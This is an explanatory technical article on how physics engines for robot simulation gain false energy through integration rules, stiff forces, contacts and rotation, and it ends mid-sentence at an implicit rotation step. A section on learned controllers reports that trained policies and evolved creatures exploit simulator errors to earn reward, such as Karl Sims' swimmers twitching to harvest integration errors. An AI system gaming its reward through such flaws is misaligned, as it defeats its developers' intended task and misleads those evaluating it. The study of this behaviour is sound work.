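# Energy injection from integration errors and solver instability in robot simulation

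## What a physics engine does in one step, and where false energy enters

A physics engine is a program that computes how bodies move under forces. Roboticists use one to test a robot, or to train its controller, before any hardware moves. The engine advances the simulated robot in short time steps, often a few thousandths of a second long, and each step introduces a small error. These errors usually stay small or cancel, but under some settings they add up to mechanical energy that no motor, spring or outside force supplied, a fault called energy injection.

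In a typical case, a four-legged robot is standing on flat ground when one of its lower legs starts to vibrate. The foot strikes the floor many times a second and leaves each strike slightly faster than it arrived. Within a moment the whole robot shoots off the ground, higher than its motors could lift it. Users of PyBullet, a free physics engine, describe something similar in the forum thread *[Interesting finding] The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*. One user's robot flew into the air whenever it began to fall over. Another user's quadruped learned to fly while being trained to jump. These reports don't establish the cause, since a wrongly entered motor limit could also throw a robot upwards. Telling a simulation error from a wrong motor limit requires comparing the energy the robot gains with the work its motors do.

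### The order of one step

The engine keeps a state, which consists of the positions q of all joints and free bodies and their velocities v. One step turns the state at time t into the state at time t + h, where h is the timestep. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Read the action. The controller has set a number for each motor, for example a torque or a target joint angle, and the engine converts it into a force at the joint.
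2. Compute the other forces that follow from the state: gravity, springs, dampers, and the apparent forces that come with rotation.
3. Detect contacts. The engine compares the shapes of the bodies and lists every pair that touches or overlaps.
4. Solve for the constraint forces. A constraint is a condition on motion, such as a joint holding together or two bodies not overlapping. The constraint solver finds the forces that enforce all constraints together, because a push on one foot changes the load on the others.
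5. Update velocity and position. The integrator is the rule that does this.

Engines differ in the details. MuJoCo, an engine common in robot learning, detects contacts before it computes motor forces, according to the *Computation* chapter of its manual. This order does no harm, because both steps depend on the same starting state. DART, another engine, differs more. According to the *Numerical Methods Primer* in its manual, it first updates the velocities as if there were no constraints, then corrects them with impulses (force multiplied by time), and only then moves the bodies.

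In all the common schemes, the engine checks for contacts only at separate instants. Suppose a foot comes down at 2 metres per second and the timestep is 5 milliseconds, so the foot travels 10 millimetres per step. If the foot is 3 millimetres above the floor at one check, the engine may detect no contact, and at the next check the foot is 7 millimetres inside the floor. A real foot could not sink into a hard floor, and the engine now has to push it out.

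### The equation of motion

At the centre of each step stands one equation, here in the notation of MuJoCo:

M dv/dt + c = τ + Jᵀf

- v is the list of velocities, with one entry for each independent way the model can move, and dv/dt is the matching list of accelerations. In an example from the manual, an arm has a ball joint (3 entries) and four hinges (4 entries), and a loose object floats beside it (6 entries), so v has 13 entries.
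- M is the inertia matrix, 13 by 13 in that example. It gives the force that each acceleration requires, and it changes with the robot's pose: an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one.
- c is the bias force. It collects gravity and the Coriolis and centrifugal terms, which arise because joints carry the limbs along curves.
- τ (tau) is the applied force: motors, springs, dampers and any push from outside.
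- f is the list of constraint forces, for example the upward push of the floor on a foot.
- J, the constraint Jacobian, converts joint velocities into velocities at the constraints, such as the speed at which a foot approaches the floor. Its transpose Jᵀ converts the constraint forces back into forces at the joints.

The matrix M always has an inverse, so once the solver has found f, the acceleration is dv/dt = M⁻¹(τ + Jᵀf − c). Most of the difficulty is in finding f, because the floor pushes only when something presses on it, and friction depends on how hard the floor pushes.

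### The energy balance

Kinetic energy is the energy of motion. For a single body moving without rotation, it is half the mass times the speed squared, and for the whole robot it is T = ½ vᵀMv. Potential energy V is the energy a system stores through its position. A raised body stores its weight times its height, and a stretched spring of stiffness k stores ½kx² at extension x. Mechanical energy is the sum, E = T + V.

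Multiplying the equation of motion by the velocities turns forces into power, the rate at which they do work. The gravity and spring terms then become changes in V. The Coriolis and centrifugal terms cancel exactly against the change in M as the robot changes shape, so they move energy between limbs without creating any. The constraint forces contribute (Jv)ᵀf. For a foot at rest on a fixed floor Jv is zero and the floor does no work. For a sliding foot friction opposes the motion, and the term is a loss. Over any stretch of time, a correct simulation therefore obeys

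change in E = motor work + work of outside forces − dissipation,

where dissipation is the energy that friction, damping and inelastic impacts turn into heat. Soft contacts, which MuJoCo uses, complicate the accounts a little, since a soft contact can take up energy like a spring and return some of it a few steps later.

Injected energy is the amount by which the change in E exceeds the right-hand side. For example, suppose that over 20 milliseconds a 10-kilogram robot's motors do 3 joules of work, its joints lose 1 joule to friction, and nobody pushes it. Its energy should rise by 2 joules. If the simulated energy rises by 7 joules, the engine has injected 5, which is enough to send the robot upwards at 1 metre per second, to a height of about 5 centimetres. If this happened every 20 milliseconds, the error would act like a hidden 250-watt motor.

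We can't expect the remainder to be exactly zero. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) check simulators by looking for quantities that should stay constant. For systems with motors and damping, they replace constant energy with the power balance, and they note that this balance has its own drift floor. It is therefore more useful to check whether the remainder is large relative to the energy of the task, and whether it grows.

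Few users see the remainder, which is the change in energy that motor work and losses don't explain. In MuJoCo, calculating potential and kinetic energy is optional, as the code in MuJoCo's *Simulation* shows, and users still have to add up the motor work and losses separately.

Some odd behaviour passes the energy check because the model itself permits it. MuJoCo lets users write a damping force as a polynomial in velocity, and the compiler does not check the signs of the coefficients. With coefficients of 1 on the linear term and −0.5 on the quadratic term, the damper brakes at low speed, but at speed 3 it pushes along the direction of motion with a force of 1.5. MuJoCo's documentation warns that such terms "inject mechanical energy into the system". Although the force is unphysical, this report counts its energy as work done by a modelled force, and a perfect integrator would reproduce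 it. Similarly, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how simulated hide-and-seek players learned to ride on top of boxes. They could do this because the designers had let players apply a force to themselves with no ground under them. Unlike the energy in these two cases, numerical energy shrinks towards zero as the timestep does.

### Timestep, substep and control period

Timesteps, control periods and substeps are easy to confuse. The timestep is how far the engine advances the state in simulated time in one update. The control period is how long each controller action stays in force, usually several timesteps. A substep is one of several shorter physics updates within a longer step.

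Isaac Lab's *Creating a Manager-Based Base Environment*, a tutorial for Nvidia's robot-training software, gives a standard example in which a cart balances a pole. The timestep is 5 milliseconds, so the physics runs at 200 Hz. A setting called decimation is 4, which means the controller issues a new action every fourth timestep, for a control period of 20 milliseconds (50 Hz). The documentation for mjlab, another training library, uses a 2-millisecond timestep and a decimation of 10, which also gives 50 Hz. If an engine splits each 5-millisecond step into two substeps, it updates the physics every 2.5 milliseconds while the actions still come at 50 Hz.

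Isaac Lab runs the physics at a shorter timestep than the rest of the training environment to keep the simulation stable, while a controller rarely needs to update its commands 200 times a second. This split limits how fast a vibration the controller can command directly. At 50 Hz, it can reverse a command every 20 milliseconds, which makes a vibration of at most 25 Hz, with eight physics timesteps in each full cycle. If a leg shakes faster than that, something inside the simulated mechanics, such as a stiff motor or a contact, is sustaining the motion between actions.

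### Why a learned controller is exposed to the errors

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller, called a policy, is a function from observations to actions, and the training algorithm adjusts it to increase a numerical reward over time. For a walking robot, the reward might be forward speed minus a penalty for motor effort. Arm's *Run and Understand a Sample Robot Simulation with Isaac Sim* lists the steps in each control period: the software applies the action, runs the physics for four timesteps, reads the new joint positions and velocities, computes the reward, and checks whether the episode should end. The reward depends on the robot's speed, regardless of whether correct physics or an engine error produced it. If an error raises forward speed with little extra motor effort, training therefore favours the actions that cause the error.

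Rare errors become frequent when many robots are simulated at once. The cart-and-pole tutorial runs 1,024 robots in parallel by default, which at 200 Hz is about 205,000 timesteps per simulated second. A fault that appears once in a million timesteps would occur about every five simulated seconds. A policy can also learn to return to an error, because MuJoCo's simulations are deterministic and the same state and actions produce the same error again. Errors that survive small changes in the starting state, such as a steady vibration, are much easier to reproduce than a launch that depends on the exact angle of one collision, because tiny differences grow quickly once contacts are involved.

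It is less clear how far this generalises. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes it as inevitable that the learning algorithm will find and exploit the smallest inaccuracies. That claim concerns simulators learned from data, and it looks too strong for a hand-written engine, because training does not favour exploiting an error unless doing so raises the reward. But any search that scores simulated motion is exposed to the problem, whether or not it uses neural networks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) records that some of Karl Sims' virtual swimmers, which were produced by evolutionary search, twitched small body parts to exploit integration errors.

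### Drift, launch and divergence

Injected energy shows itself in three ways, and they call for different responses.

Slow drift is a small energy gain repeated over many timesteps. A gain of one part in ten thousand per step is too small to see on screen, but at 200 Hz it raises the energy by 22 per cent in ten seconds. A pendulum swings a little higher each time, or a walking robot needs a little less effort than it should. A policy can come to depend on this extra energy without anyone noticing.

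In a sudden launch, the robot gains false energy within a few steps, usually at a contact or a joint. It jumps, spins or flies off, and the simulation may then continue normally. All the numbers stay finite, so a check for invalid values does not catch a robot rising at 10 metres per second, and a reward for height or speed counts the launch as success.

Divergence means the numbers grow until they are infinite or undefined. Simulately's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a community guide to robot simulators, quotes MuJoCo's warning, "Nan, Inf or huge value in QACC", where Nan stands for "not a number" and QACC is the list of accelerations. In the guide's example, the warning comes 0.06 seconds into the simulation, which would be the twelfth step with a 5-millisecond timestep. The guide lists large joint forces, too long a timestep and severe collisions between a robot's own parts as the usual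 causes. MuJoCo checks positions, velocities and accelerations in every step, and if it finds invalid or very large values, it resets the simulation and raises a warning. This makes divergence the easiest outcome to notice, unless the training program discards the warnings, in which case the reset appears in the data only as an unexplained jump.

### Five places where false energy enters

The integrator advances continuous motion in finite steps, and depending on its rule, a vibrating body can gain or lose a little energy in every cycle. Rotation adds another error because the forces on fast-spinning bodies and linked joints change direction as the bodies turn within a step. Stiff springs, dampers and motor gains produce forces that change too quickly with position or velocity for the timestep, so a correction can overshoot by more than the error it was meant to remove. When bodies overlap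 or a joint drifts apart, a stabilisation term pushes them back into place, which can leave them with extra speed. Many constraint solvers approximate the forces iteratively and stop after a fixed maximum number of iterations, so the engine may move the robot with forces that do not yet satisfy all the constraints together.

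## How the integration rule raises or lowers the energy of a vibrating body

An integrator can add energy even when the model has no contacts and every force is correct. A mass that slides without friction on a spring shows this. The total energy of the mass and spring should stay constant, so any change in the simulation comes from the integrator. Many parts of a robot move like this mass when the movement is small, such as a leg held in place by a springy motor or a foot pressing on a soft floor.

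Let x be the distance of the mass from its resting point and v its velocity. The spring pulls back in proportion to x, so

dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −ω²x.

Here ω (omega) is the natural frequency in radians per second, equal to the square root of the ratio of stiffness to mass. One full vibration takes 2π/ω seconds. The energy per kilogram, kinetic plus spring, is ½(v² + ω²x²).

The examples below use a 1-kilogram mass on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, which gives ω = 10 rad/s and a period of 0.63 seconds. The mass starts at rest 10 centimetres from the centre, with 0.5 joules stored in the spring. The timestep h is 10 milliseconds, which gives about 63 steps per period. The energy errors of all four rules depend only on z = hω, which is 0.1 here.

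### One step under each rule

In the formulas, a dash marks the value at the end of the step. Explicit Euler, the simplest rule, uses only values from the start:

x′ = x + hv
v′ = v − hω²x

In the first step the mass does not move, because its starting velocity is zero, but it picks up a speed of 0.1 metres per second. The spring still holds its full 0.5 joules and the mass now has 0.005 joules of kinetic energy, so the total energy has risen by 1 per cent.

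Semi-implicit Euler updates the velocity first and moves the mass with the new velocity:

v′ = v − hω²x
x′ = x + hv′

The mass now moves 1 millimetre inwards in the first step. The spring loses 0.00995 joules, about twice the energy the mass gains, so the total energy falls by 1 per cent.

Implicit Euler takes both the velocity and the force from the end of the step:

x′ = x + hv′
v′ = v − hω²x′

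The unknown values appear on both sides of the equations, so the engine has to solve for them. For the spring, the solution is simply x′ = (x + hv)/(1 + z²) and v′ = (v − hω²x)/(1 + z²). For a robot, whose forces depend on its pose in complicated ways, the engine must solve a large system of equations or approximate it.

Fourth-order Runge-Kutta, or RK4, samples the motion four times within the step and takes a weighted average. Write y for the pair (x, v) and g(y) for its rate of change, (v, −ω²x). Then

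k₁ = g(y)
k₂ = g(y + ½hk₁)
k₃ = g(y + ½hk₂)
k₄ = g(y + hk₃)
y′ = y + (h/6)(k₁ + 2k₂ + 2k₃ + k₄)

For the spring, these five lines reduce to

x′ = cx + sv/ω
v′ = cv − sωx

with c = 1 − z²/2 + z⁴/24 and s = z − z³/6. The exact motion has the same form, with c = cos z and s = sin z. RK4 keeps the first few terms of the series for the cosine and the sine.

### The energy after one step and after a thousand

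To find the energy effect of explicit Euler, square the two new values and add them:

v′² + ω²x′² = v² − 2hω²xv + h²ω⁴x² + ω²x² + 2hω²xv + h²ω²v² = (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²).

The terms in xv cancel, and the energy grows by the factor 1 + z² in every step, wherever the mass is. With z = 0.1 the factor is 1.01, so the energy doubles in about 70 steps, or 0.7 seconds. After 1,000 steps the energy is about 21,000 times its starting value, and a mass that began 10 centimetres from the centre swings out to more than 14 metres.

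A shorter timestep slows the energy growth but does not stop it. Over the same ten simulated seconds, a 1-millisecond timestep still multiplies the energy by 2.7. *Geometric integrators and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method* (2017) calls the rule "completely unsuitable" for the oscillator and also rejects it for more complicated vibrating systems. The MuJoCo manual presents the rule only for teaching, and the engine does not offer it.

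The two lines of implicit Euler rearrange to x = x′ − hv′ and v = v′ + hω²x′, which is explicit Euler run backwards in time. By the same algebra, each step divides the energy by 1 + z². The energy halves in about 70 steps, and after 1,000 steps one part in 21,000 is left. The mass comes to rest even though the model contains no damping.

Semi-implicit Euler neither gains nor loses energy in the long run, because it keeps a slightly different quantity exactly constant:

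Q = v² + ω²x² − hω²xv.

To check this, we can use v − hω²x = v′ to write Q at the start of the step as vv′ + ω²x². At the end of the step, x′ − hv′ = x, so Q is v′² + ω²x′x. Substituting v = v′ + hω²x into the first expression and x′ = x + hv′ into the second gives v′² + ω²x² + hω²xv′ in both cases.

The first two terms of Q are twice the true energy per kilogram. The third term never exceeds z/2 times their sum, so the true energy stays close to a constant as long as z is below 2. In the worked example, it moves between about 95 and 105 per cent of its starting value, rising and falling twice in each vibration.

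*Computational Physics* (2015) uses a small pendulum to explain why the energy errors of semi-implicit Euler cancel. To leading order, each step changes the energy by z²(T − V), where T is the kinetic and V the potential energy at that moment. The pendulum therefore loses energy near the turning points, where V is larger, and gains it near the centre, where T is larger. T and V have the same average over a full vibration, so the gains and losses cancel. With explicit Euler, each step changes the energy by z²(T + V), so the energy always increases.

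For RK4 the energy factor is c² + s², and multiplying it out gives

1 − z⁶/72 + z⁸/576.

At z = 0.1, this is a loss of 14 parts in a billion per step, or 0.0014 per cent over 1,000 steps. But at z = √6, about 2.45, RK4 removes three quarters of the energy in a single step. Above z = 2√2, about 2.83, the last term is large enough to make the energy grow.

| Rule | Effect on energy in one step | Energy after 1,000 steps at z = 0.1 (start = 1) | Energy stays bounded for | Force evaluations per step |
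|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | multiplies by 1 + z² | about 21,000 | no timestep | 1 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | rises and falls; Q is constant | between 0.95 and 1.05 | z below 2 | 1 |
| Implicit Euler | divides by 1 + z² | about 0.00005 | every timestep | 1, plus solving for the new state |
| RK4 | multiplies by 1 − z⁶/72 + z⁸/576 | 0.999986 | z up to 2√2 | 4 |

A more accurate integration rule can still add energy. The common second-order Runge-Kutta rule (RK2) is more accurate per step than any of the Euler rules, but it multiplies the spring's energy by 1 + z⁴/4 at each step, a gain of 2.5 per cent over 1,000 steps in the worked example. *Time-symmetry, symplecticity and stability of Euler-Maclaurin and Lanczos-Dyche integration* (2019) shows the same growth in plots of the oscillator, where energy rises more slowly with RK2 than with explicit Euler.

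### The stability limit of semi-implicit Euler

The constant Q also shows when semi-implicit Euler breaks down. Writing u for ωx, it becomes u² − zuv + v². For z below 2, the states that share one value of Q lie on a closed ellipse, and the mass cannot leave it. At z = 2 the expression turns into (u − v)², which is zero all along the line u = v, so the state can run off to infinity without changing Q. The stability limit is therefore

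h = 2/ω.

*Explicit Time Mimetic Discretizations Of Wave Equations* (2020) derives the limit the same way, by requiring the conserved quantity to be positive. Its test code was stable at 1.99 and unstable at 2.30.

The behavior changes abruptly at the limit, and beyond it the energy diverges rather than drifts. At z = 2.1, each step moves the mass to the opposite side and 1.88 times as far out, so its energy grows about 3.5-fold per step and reaches tens of billions of times its starting value within 20 steps.

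A robot can vibrate in many ways, and the fastest vibration limits the timestep. *Geometric integrators and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method* shows why for linear systems, using a change of variables to split them into separate oscillators, each with its own frequency. With a 5-millisecond timestep, the frequency limit is 400 rad/s, or about 64 vibrations per second. A light, stiffly held part that vibrates faster than this can make the whole simulation diverge, even if the rest of the robot moves slowly.

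Staying just below the limit is not enough for a useful result. At z = 1.9, the simulated mass vibrates 32 per cent too fast, and its true energy can vary by a factor of 39 within one vibration.

"Implicit" means different things in engine menus. Three of MuJoCo's integrators (Euler, implicitfast and implicit) estimate forces at the end of the step by accounting for changes in velocity but not in position. An undamped spring's force depends only on position, so on this test system all three behave as semi-implicit Euler and share its stability limit. MuJoCo's discrete integrator, which the MuJoCo manual dates to September 2026 and describes as still under development, also accounts for changes in position. For a single undamped spring, its formula reduces to implicit Euler, so it is stable at any timestep and reduces the energy by a factor of 1 + z² at each step.

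### Symplectic and variational integrators

Semi-implicit Euler behaves well for a geometric reason. The state of the mass can be plotted as a point, with position on one axis and momentum on the other. Real frictionless motion carries a small patch of neighbouring states around this plot and may stretch it, but its area stays the same. *A Geometric Approach to Structure-Preserving Integrators for Mechanical Systems* (Vivek, Martin de Diego and Banavar, 2026) calculates how three of the rules affect this area for the mass on a spring. Explicit Euler multiplies it by 1 + z² in each step, implicit Euler divides it by the same factor, and semi-implicit Euler leaves it unchanged.

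An integrator is symplectic if it preserves this structure. For one position and one momentum, that means preserving area. For a linear system with n positions and n momenta, the matrix A that maps the old state to the new one must satisfy AᵀΩA = Ω, where Ω has the n-by-n identity matrix in its upper right block, its negative in the lower left block, and zeros elsewhere.

Preserving area alone does not guarantee bounded motion. At z = 2.1, semi-implicit Euler still preserves area exactly, but it stretches the patch in one direction while squeezing it in another, and the mass flies off. Backward error analysis shows why the energy stays bounded at smaller timesteps. This technique finds a slightly different equation that the computed motion follows almost exactly. *Dynamics, numerical analysis, and some geometry* (2017) explains that, for a symplectic integrator, every correction in this modified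 equation comes from an energy function. The computed motion is then the motion of a nearby mechanical system, which conserves its own energy. For the mass on a spring, this energy is Q multiplied by a constant.

For most systems the nearby energy is only nearly constant, but it stays so for a very long time. According to *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems* (2021), the error in the true energy stays within a band whose width is proportional to hᵖ, where h is the timestep and p is the order of the integrator (1 for semi-implicit Euler). For other integrators the error is generally proportional to time as well as to hᵖ. *Symplectic integrators in sub-Riemannian geometry* gives the time for which the band is guaranteed as e^(h₀/2h), where h₀ depends on the system, so halving the timestep squares this factor. Both results assume that the motion stays within a bounded region.

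Variational integrators reach the same property by another route. In mechanics, the path that a system takes between two moments makes a quantity called the action stationary, meaning that small changes to the path do not alter it to first order. The action is the kinetic minus the potential energy, added up over time. A variational integrator replaces this continuous sum with one over timesteps and looks for the positions that make the new sum stationary. For the mass on a spring, with one simple choice of sum, each position xₖ must satisfy

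xₖ₊₁ − 2xₖ + xₖ₋₁ = −h²ω²xₖ,

which is semi-implicit Euler with the velocities eliminated. The Störmer-Verlet method, popular in molecular simulation, is also variational, and consists of two semi-implicit half steps with the order of the updates reversed in the second.

A variational integrator also keeps linear momentum exactly constant if moving the whole system leaves the action sum unchanged, and angular momentum exactly constant if turning the system does. Vivek and colleagues simulate a body orbiting another under gravity for 3,000 steps at a timestep of 0.01. Under RK2, the orbit gains energy and spirals outwards. Störmer-Verlet, a variational integrator, keeps the energy bounded and the angular momentum exact, although the orbit slowly turns.

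In the same work, Vivek and colleagues simulate a pendulum using coordinates that must stay on the surface of a cylinder. They move the state back onto the cylinder after every RK2 step, so the position condition holds, but the energy still grows without bound.

### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee requires a fixed timestep, because Q contains h. Suppose a program uses steps of 10 milliseconds while the mass passes the centre and 5 milliseconds near the turning points. Under semi-implicit Euler, the mass gains energy near the centre and loses it near the turning points, so the shorter steps reduce only the losses. Its energy grows by about 10 per cent in every vibration and doubles in seven. A scheme that shortens the timestep whenever the spring force is large would follow this pattern and inject energy, even though each step looks harmless on its own.

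Contacts break the guarantee for a different reason. The theory assumes forces that vary smoothly, but a floor's push starts suddenly, usually partway through a step. For example, suppose a ball hits a floor at 1 metre per second, with no gravity, and the floor acts as a perfectly elastic spring with ω = 120 rad/s. At a 10-millisecond timestep, z is 1.2, well below the limit. If a step ends exactly when the ball touches the floor, semi-implicit Euler sends the ball back at 1.25 metres per second, with 55 per cent more energy than it arrived with. If the ball is already 5 millimetres inside the floor when contact is first detected, it leaves at 0.84 metres per second, with 29 per cent less energy.

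Such a bounce multiplies the energy by a factor between 1 − z²/4 and 1/(1 − z²/4), depending on where the impact falls within the timestep. At z = 0.2 the error is at most about 1 per cent. The errors from bounces at random moments partly cancel, but a motion whose impacts keep falling where they add energy could gain energy at every bounce.

With friction or damping, the energy should fall, and the integrator needs to make it fall at the right rate. *A Projected Semiexplicit Integrator for Dissipative Systems with Configuration-Dependent Kinetic Energy* (2026) describes one recent integrator designed to do this. It keeps two copies of the system, advances them together and then brings them back into agreement. For the spring, each copy follows Störmer-Verlet and has the same stability limit, z = 2. Averaging the two copies changes phase-space area by a factor of 1 + z⁶/64 instead of preserving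 it. With an exact projection in place of the average, the method conserves the energy of an undamped spring at any timestep size, and with damping it shrinks the motion by the correct exponential factor. In the nonlinear test systems, however, the usable timestep again had an upper limit.

The inertia matrix of a jointed robot changes as its limbs fold and stretch. The MuJoCo manual notes that this makes variational integrators necessarily implicit, so each step takes more computation. The usual form of semi-implicit Euler avoids this extra computation, but it is no longer exactly symplectic for such a robot, so its good results on the spring may not carry over. Researchers have extended variational integrators to damping and rigid contact, but *Realizing Robotic Swimming with Unified Fluid-Robot Multiphysics* (2025) still calls them unconventional in physics simulation. It says this is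 partly because they describe a robot by positions alone, while standard simulators keep both positions and velocities.

### Drift in simulated mechanisms

*Dojo* (Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues, 2022) introduced a physics engine built around a variational integrator and includes the best-known comparison of energy drift in robot simulators. The test simulates an "astronaut", a humanoid floating freely with no gravity, contacts, joint limits, springs or damping. It starts at rest, and its motors apply random torques for one second. The motors act only between parts of the body, so total momentum should remain zero, and energy should stay constant once they stop. Howell and colleagues measured momentum after that second and energy over the following 100 seconds, with timesteps from 1 to 100 milliseconds.

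MuJoCo drifted in every case. Dojo kept linear and angular momentum constant to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and its energy showed small bounded oscillations that shrank with the timestep, as the theory predicts. The result is good evidence for variational integration in free motion but weaker evidence about MuJoCo, because the paper describes MuJoCo as offering both semi-implicit Euler and RK4 and does not state which one the test used. MuJoCo has also gained other integrators since. To achieve its accuracy, Dojo has to solve a nonlinear problem in every step, with no guarantee of finding a solution.

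More recent tests fit the spring formulas well where the integrator is the only source of error. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael simulated an Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, swinging for 40 seconds under RK4 with its motor off. The relative energy error was 0.00065 at a timestep of 0.2 seconds, the default in the Gymnasium library, and about 2 parts in 10 billion at 0.01 seconds. They report that the error scaled with the timestep to the power 4.95. The spring formula predicts a fifth power, since RK4 loses a fraction z⁶/72 of its energy per step and the number of steps in a given time is proportional to 1/h.

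Implicit Euler also loses energy in simulations of soft robots. *A General Lie-Group Framework for Continuum Soft Robot Modeling* (2026) compares it with a variational integrator on a flexible rod clamped at one end. The rod's vibration decayed under implicit Euler at a 10-millisecond timestep, but the variational integrator kept the amplitude nearly constant, and the energy fluctuated only slightly.

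The cause of an energy change is harder to identify in a complete engine. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) simulated an undamped pendulum in three engines at 180 steps per second with default solver settings. Over 3,000 recorded frames, about 100 simulated seconds, Isaac Sim lost 3.4 per cent of the initial energy and Newton lost 2.2 per cent, while Genesis gained 4.1 per cent. The Genesis gain is roughly 2 parts in a million per step. Explicit Euler would have added nearly 1 part in a thousand per step to a small swing of the same pendulum, so it cannot explain the gain. Genesis also produced a period about two and a half times that of the real pendulum, which suggests a fault in how it handled the joint or the model.

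Joints can reverse the sign of the energy error in other engines too. In *Kamino*, Tsounis, Maloisel and colleagues (2026) simulated four bars joined in a closed loop by frictionless hinges and swinging under gravity. At 1,000 steps per second, numerical integration drained energy in all the solvers they compared. But MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, gained energy when they stiffened the artificial springs that hold the loop closed. The gain was largest at the middle stiffness setting, and they suspect a resonance.

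RK4 often performs better than the other rules when a mechanism has no friction or contacts. According to the MuJoCo manual, it is "qualitatively better than the single-step methods" in both stability and accuracy on energy-conserving systems. This held even when the other rules used a timestep four times shorter, which equalizes the computation because RK4 evaluates the forces four times per step. The spring formulas support the claim about accuracy. With equal computation, semi-implicit Euler would run at z = 0.025 in the worked example, and its energy would swing by about 1.25 per cent either way. RK4 would take two and a half simulated hours to lose that much energy.

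The manual's claim about stability does not hold for a single spring. For the same amount of computation, semi-implicit Euler stays stable at vibration frequencies up to 2.8 times RK4's limit. The claim must therefore rest on other systems, and the manual's example is a complicated pendulum with several linked parts. This pendulum quickly diverges under MuJoCo's Euler and implicitfast integrators, loses energy under implicit, and conserves energy well under RK4.

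## Energy gained by spinning bodies and linked joints

Semi-implicit Euler moves a mass using its new velocity, which keeps the energy error bounded when the force depends on position, as a spring's does. Rotation introduces forces that depend on velocity, and semi-implicit Euler treats these as explicit Euler would. As a result, even a body spinning freely in empty space can gain energy at every step.

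Let w be the body's angular velocity, a vector that points along the axis of rotation and whose length is the turning rate in radians per second. The inertia tensor I is a 3-by-3 matrix that converts w into the angular momentum, I w. In a frame fixed to the body, I does not change. If the frame follows the body's three principal axes, which for a box run parallel to its edges, only the diagonal entries of I differ from zero. With no outside torque, Euler's rotation equation is

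I dw/dt = −w × (I w).

The right-hand side is the gyroscopic term. The cross product × gives a vector perpendicular to both factors, or zero if they are parallel. The term is therefore zero when the body spins exactly about a principal axis, because w and I w are then parallel. In any other spin, the axis of rotation moves through the body, which wobbles or tumbles.

The gyroscopic term changes the angular velocity w without changing the body's true kinetic energy, ½wᵀIw. A torque does work at a rate equal to its dot product with w, and the gyroscopic term is always perpendicular to w, so it does no work.

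### The gain in one explicit step

Write a for the angular acceleration, −I⁻¹(w × I w). An explicit step sets w′ = w + ha, and the new energy is

½w′ᵀIw′ = ½wᵀIw + h wᵀIa + ½h² aᵀIa.

The middle term is h times the power of the gyroscopic term, which is zero. The last term is positive unless a is zero, so every step adds energy unless the body spins about a principal axis. Writing the step in world coordinates gives the same result, because turning the body about the new axis w′ doesn't change where that axis lies within the body.

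For example, take a body with I = diag(1, 2, 3) kg m², w = (1, 10, 1) rad/s and a timestep of 0.01 seconds:

- I w = (1, 20, 3), and w × I w = (10, −2, 10).
- a = (−10, 1, −3.33), so w′ = (0.9, 10.01, 0.967).
- aᵀIa = 135.3, so the energy rises by ½ × 0.0001 × 135.3 = 0.0068 joules, from 102 to 102.0068.

This is a gain of 66 parts per million, but later steps can add much more. The body spins almost about its middle axis, which is unstable, so it soon flips over. Halfway through a flip, the second component of w passes through zero while the other two reach about 10 and 6 rad/s. One explicit step at that moment adds 0.34 per cent, about fifty times as much.

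Each gain in energy also makes the next one larger, because a and the fraction of energy gained per step both grow with the square of the spin rate. With a spring, by contrast, explicit Euler multiplies the energy by the same factor at every step. Halving the timestep cuts the gain per step to a quarter and the gain per second to a half, which only delays the divergence.

Erin Catto (2015) gives the same explanation in *Numerical Methods*, a talk for game programmers. The velocity update extrapolates a torque that is quadratic in angular velocity, so the update easily diverges. His simulation of a spinning capsule diverged under semi-implicit Euler.

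### Coriolis and centrifugal forces in linked joints

The energy balance of a chain of links relies on the Coriolis and centrifugal terms cancelling against the change in the inertia matrix M. The engine handles the two separately. It first updates the velocities with the old M, then moves the joints, which changes M. The resulting energy changes cancel to first order in the time step h and leave a remainder proportional to h².

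A two-joint mechanism shows what the remainder looks like. A 1-kilogram mass slides without friction along a weightless arm, which turns freely about a hinge. Let r be the distance of the mass from the hinge, s its speed along the arm, and w the turning rate, now a single number. The accelerations are

ds/dt = rw² (centrifugal) and dw/dt = −2sw/r (Coriolis).

Nothing pushes the mass, so it really moves in a straight line at constant speed. One step of semi-implicit Euler changes its energy by approximately

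(3/2)h²w²(r²w² − s²).

If the mass starts 1 metre from the hinge with w = 10 rad/s and s = 0, a 10-millisecond step raises the energy from 50 to 51.5 joules, or 3 per cent. A 2-millisecond step raises it by 0.12 per cent. Once the mass moves mainly along the arm, the steps remove energy. The error of a linked mechanism can therefore be a gain or a loss, unlike that of a single free body, but the gains and losses need not cancel. If the mass comes in from far away, passes the hinge and leaves, the gains are larger than the losses.

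Joints that close a loop need a related correction. Suppose a pin holds two links together and moves in a circle of radius 0.5 metres at 2 metres per second. To stay on the circle, it must accelerate inwards at 8 m/s². Differentiating the joint condition Jv = 0 with respect to time gives J dv/dt + (dJ/dt)v = 0, and the second term contains this inward acceleration. If the solver leaves out that term, the links start to separate in each step and the stabilisation term has to pull them back.

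MuJoCo's developers added the missing term to two types of joint constraint in version 3.7.0, in April (*Changelog*, 2026). They report that the change significantly improves the stability of mechanisms such as four-bar linkages. The four-bar loop in the *Kamino* comparison gained energy under MuJoCo Warp, but it is unclear whether the missing term contributed.

### Ways to stop the gain

The simplest way to stop a free body from gaining energy is to drop the gyroscopic term. The angular velocity and energy then stay constant, but the body never tumbles, and its angular momentum changes direction without any torque. Catto used this method for many years and describes the result as too stable. His capsule spun forever, and in the game *Diablo 3* a creature's slender staff spun more than it should. Adding rolling resistance did not make the capsule's motion plausible.

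Some programmers store angular momentum instead of angular velocity, which removes the gyroscopic term from the equation. The engine still needs the angular velocity to turn the body, and must compute it by dividing the momentum by an inertia tensor that depends on the new orientation. Catto points out that using the old tensor instead loses the correct rotation.

An implicit step keeps the term but evaluates it at the end of the step:

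I(w′ − w) = −h w′ × (I w′).

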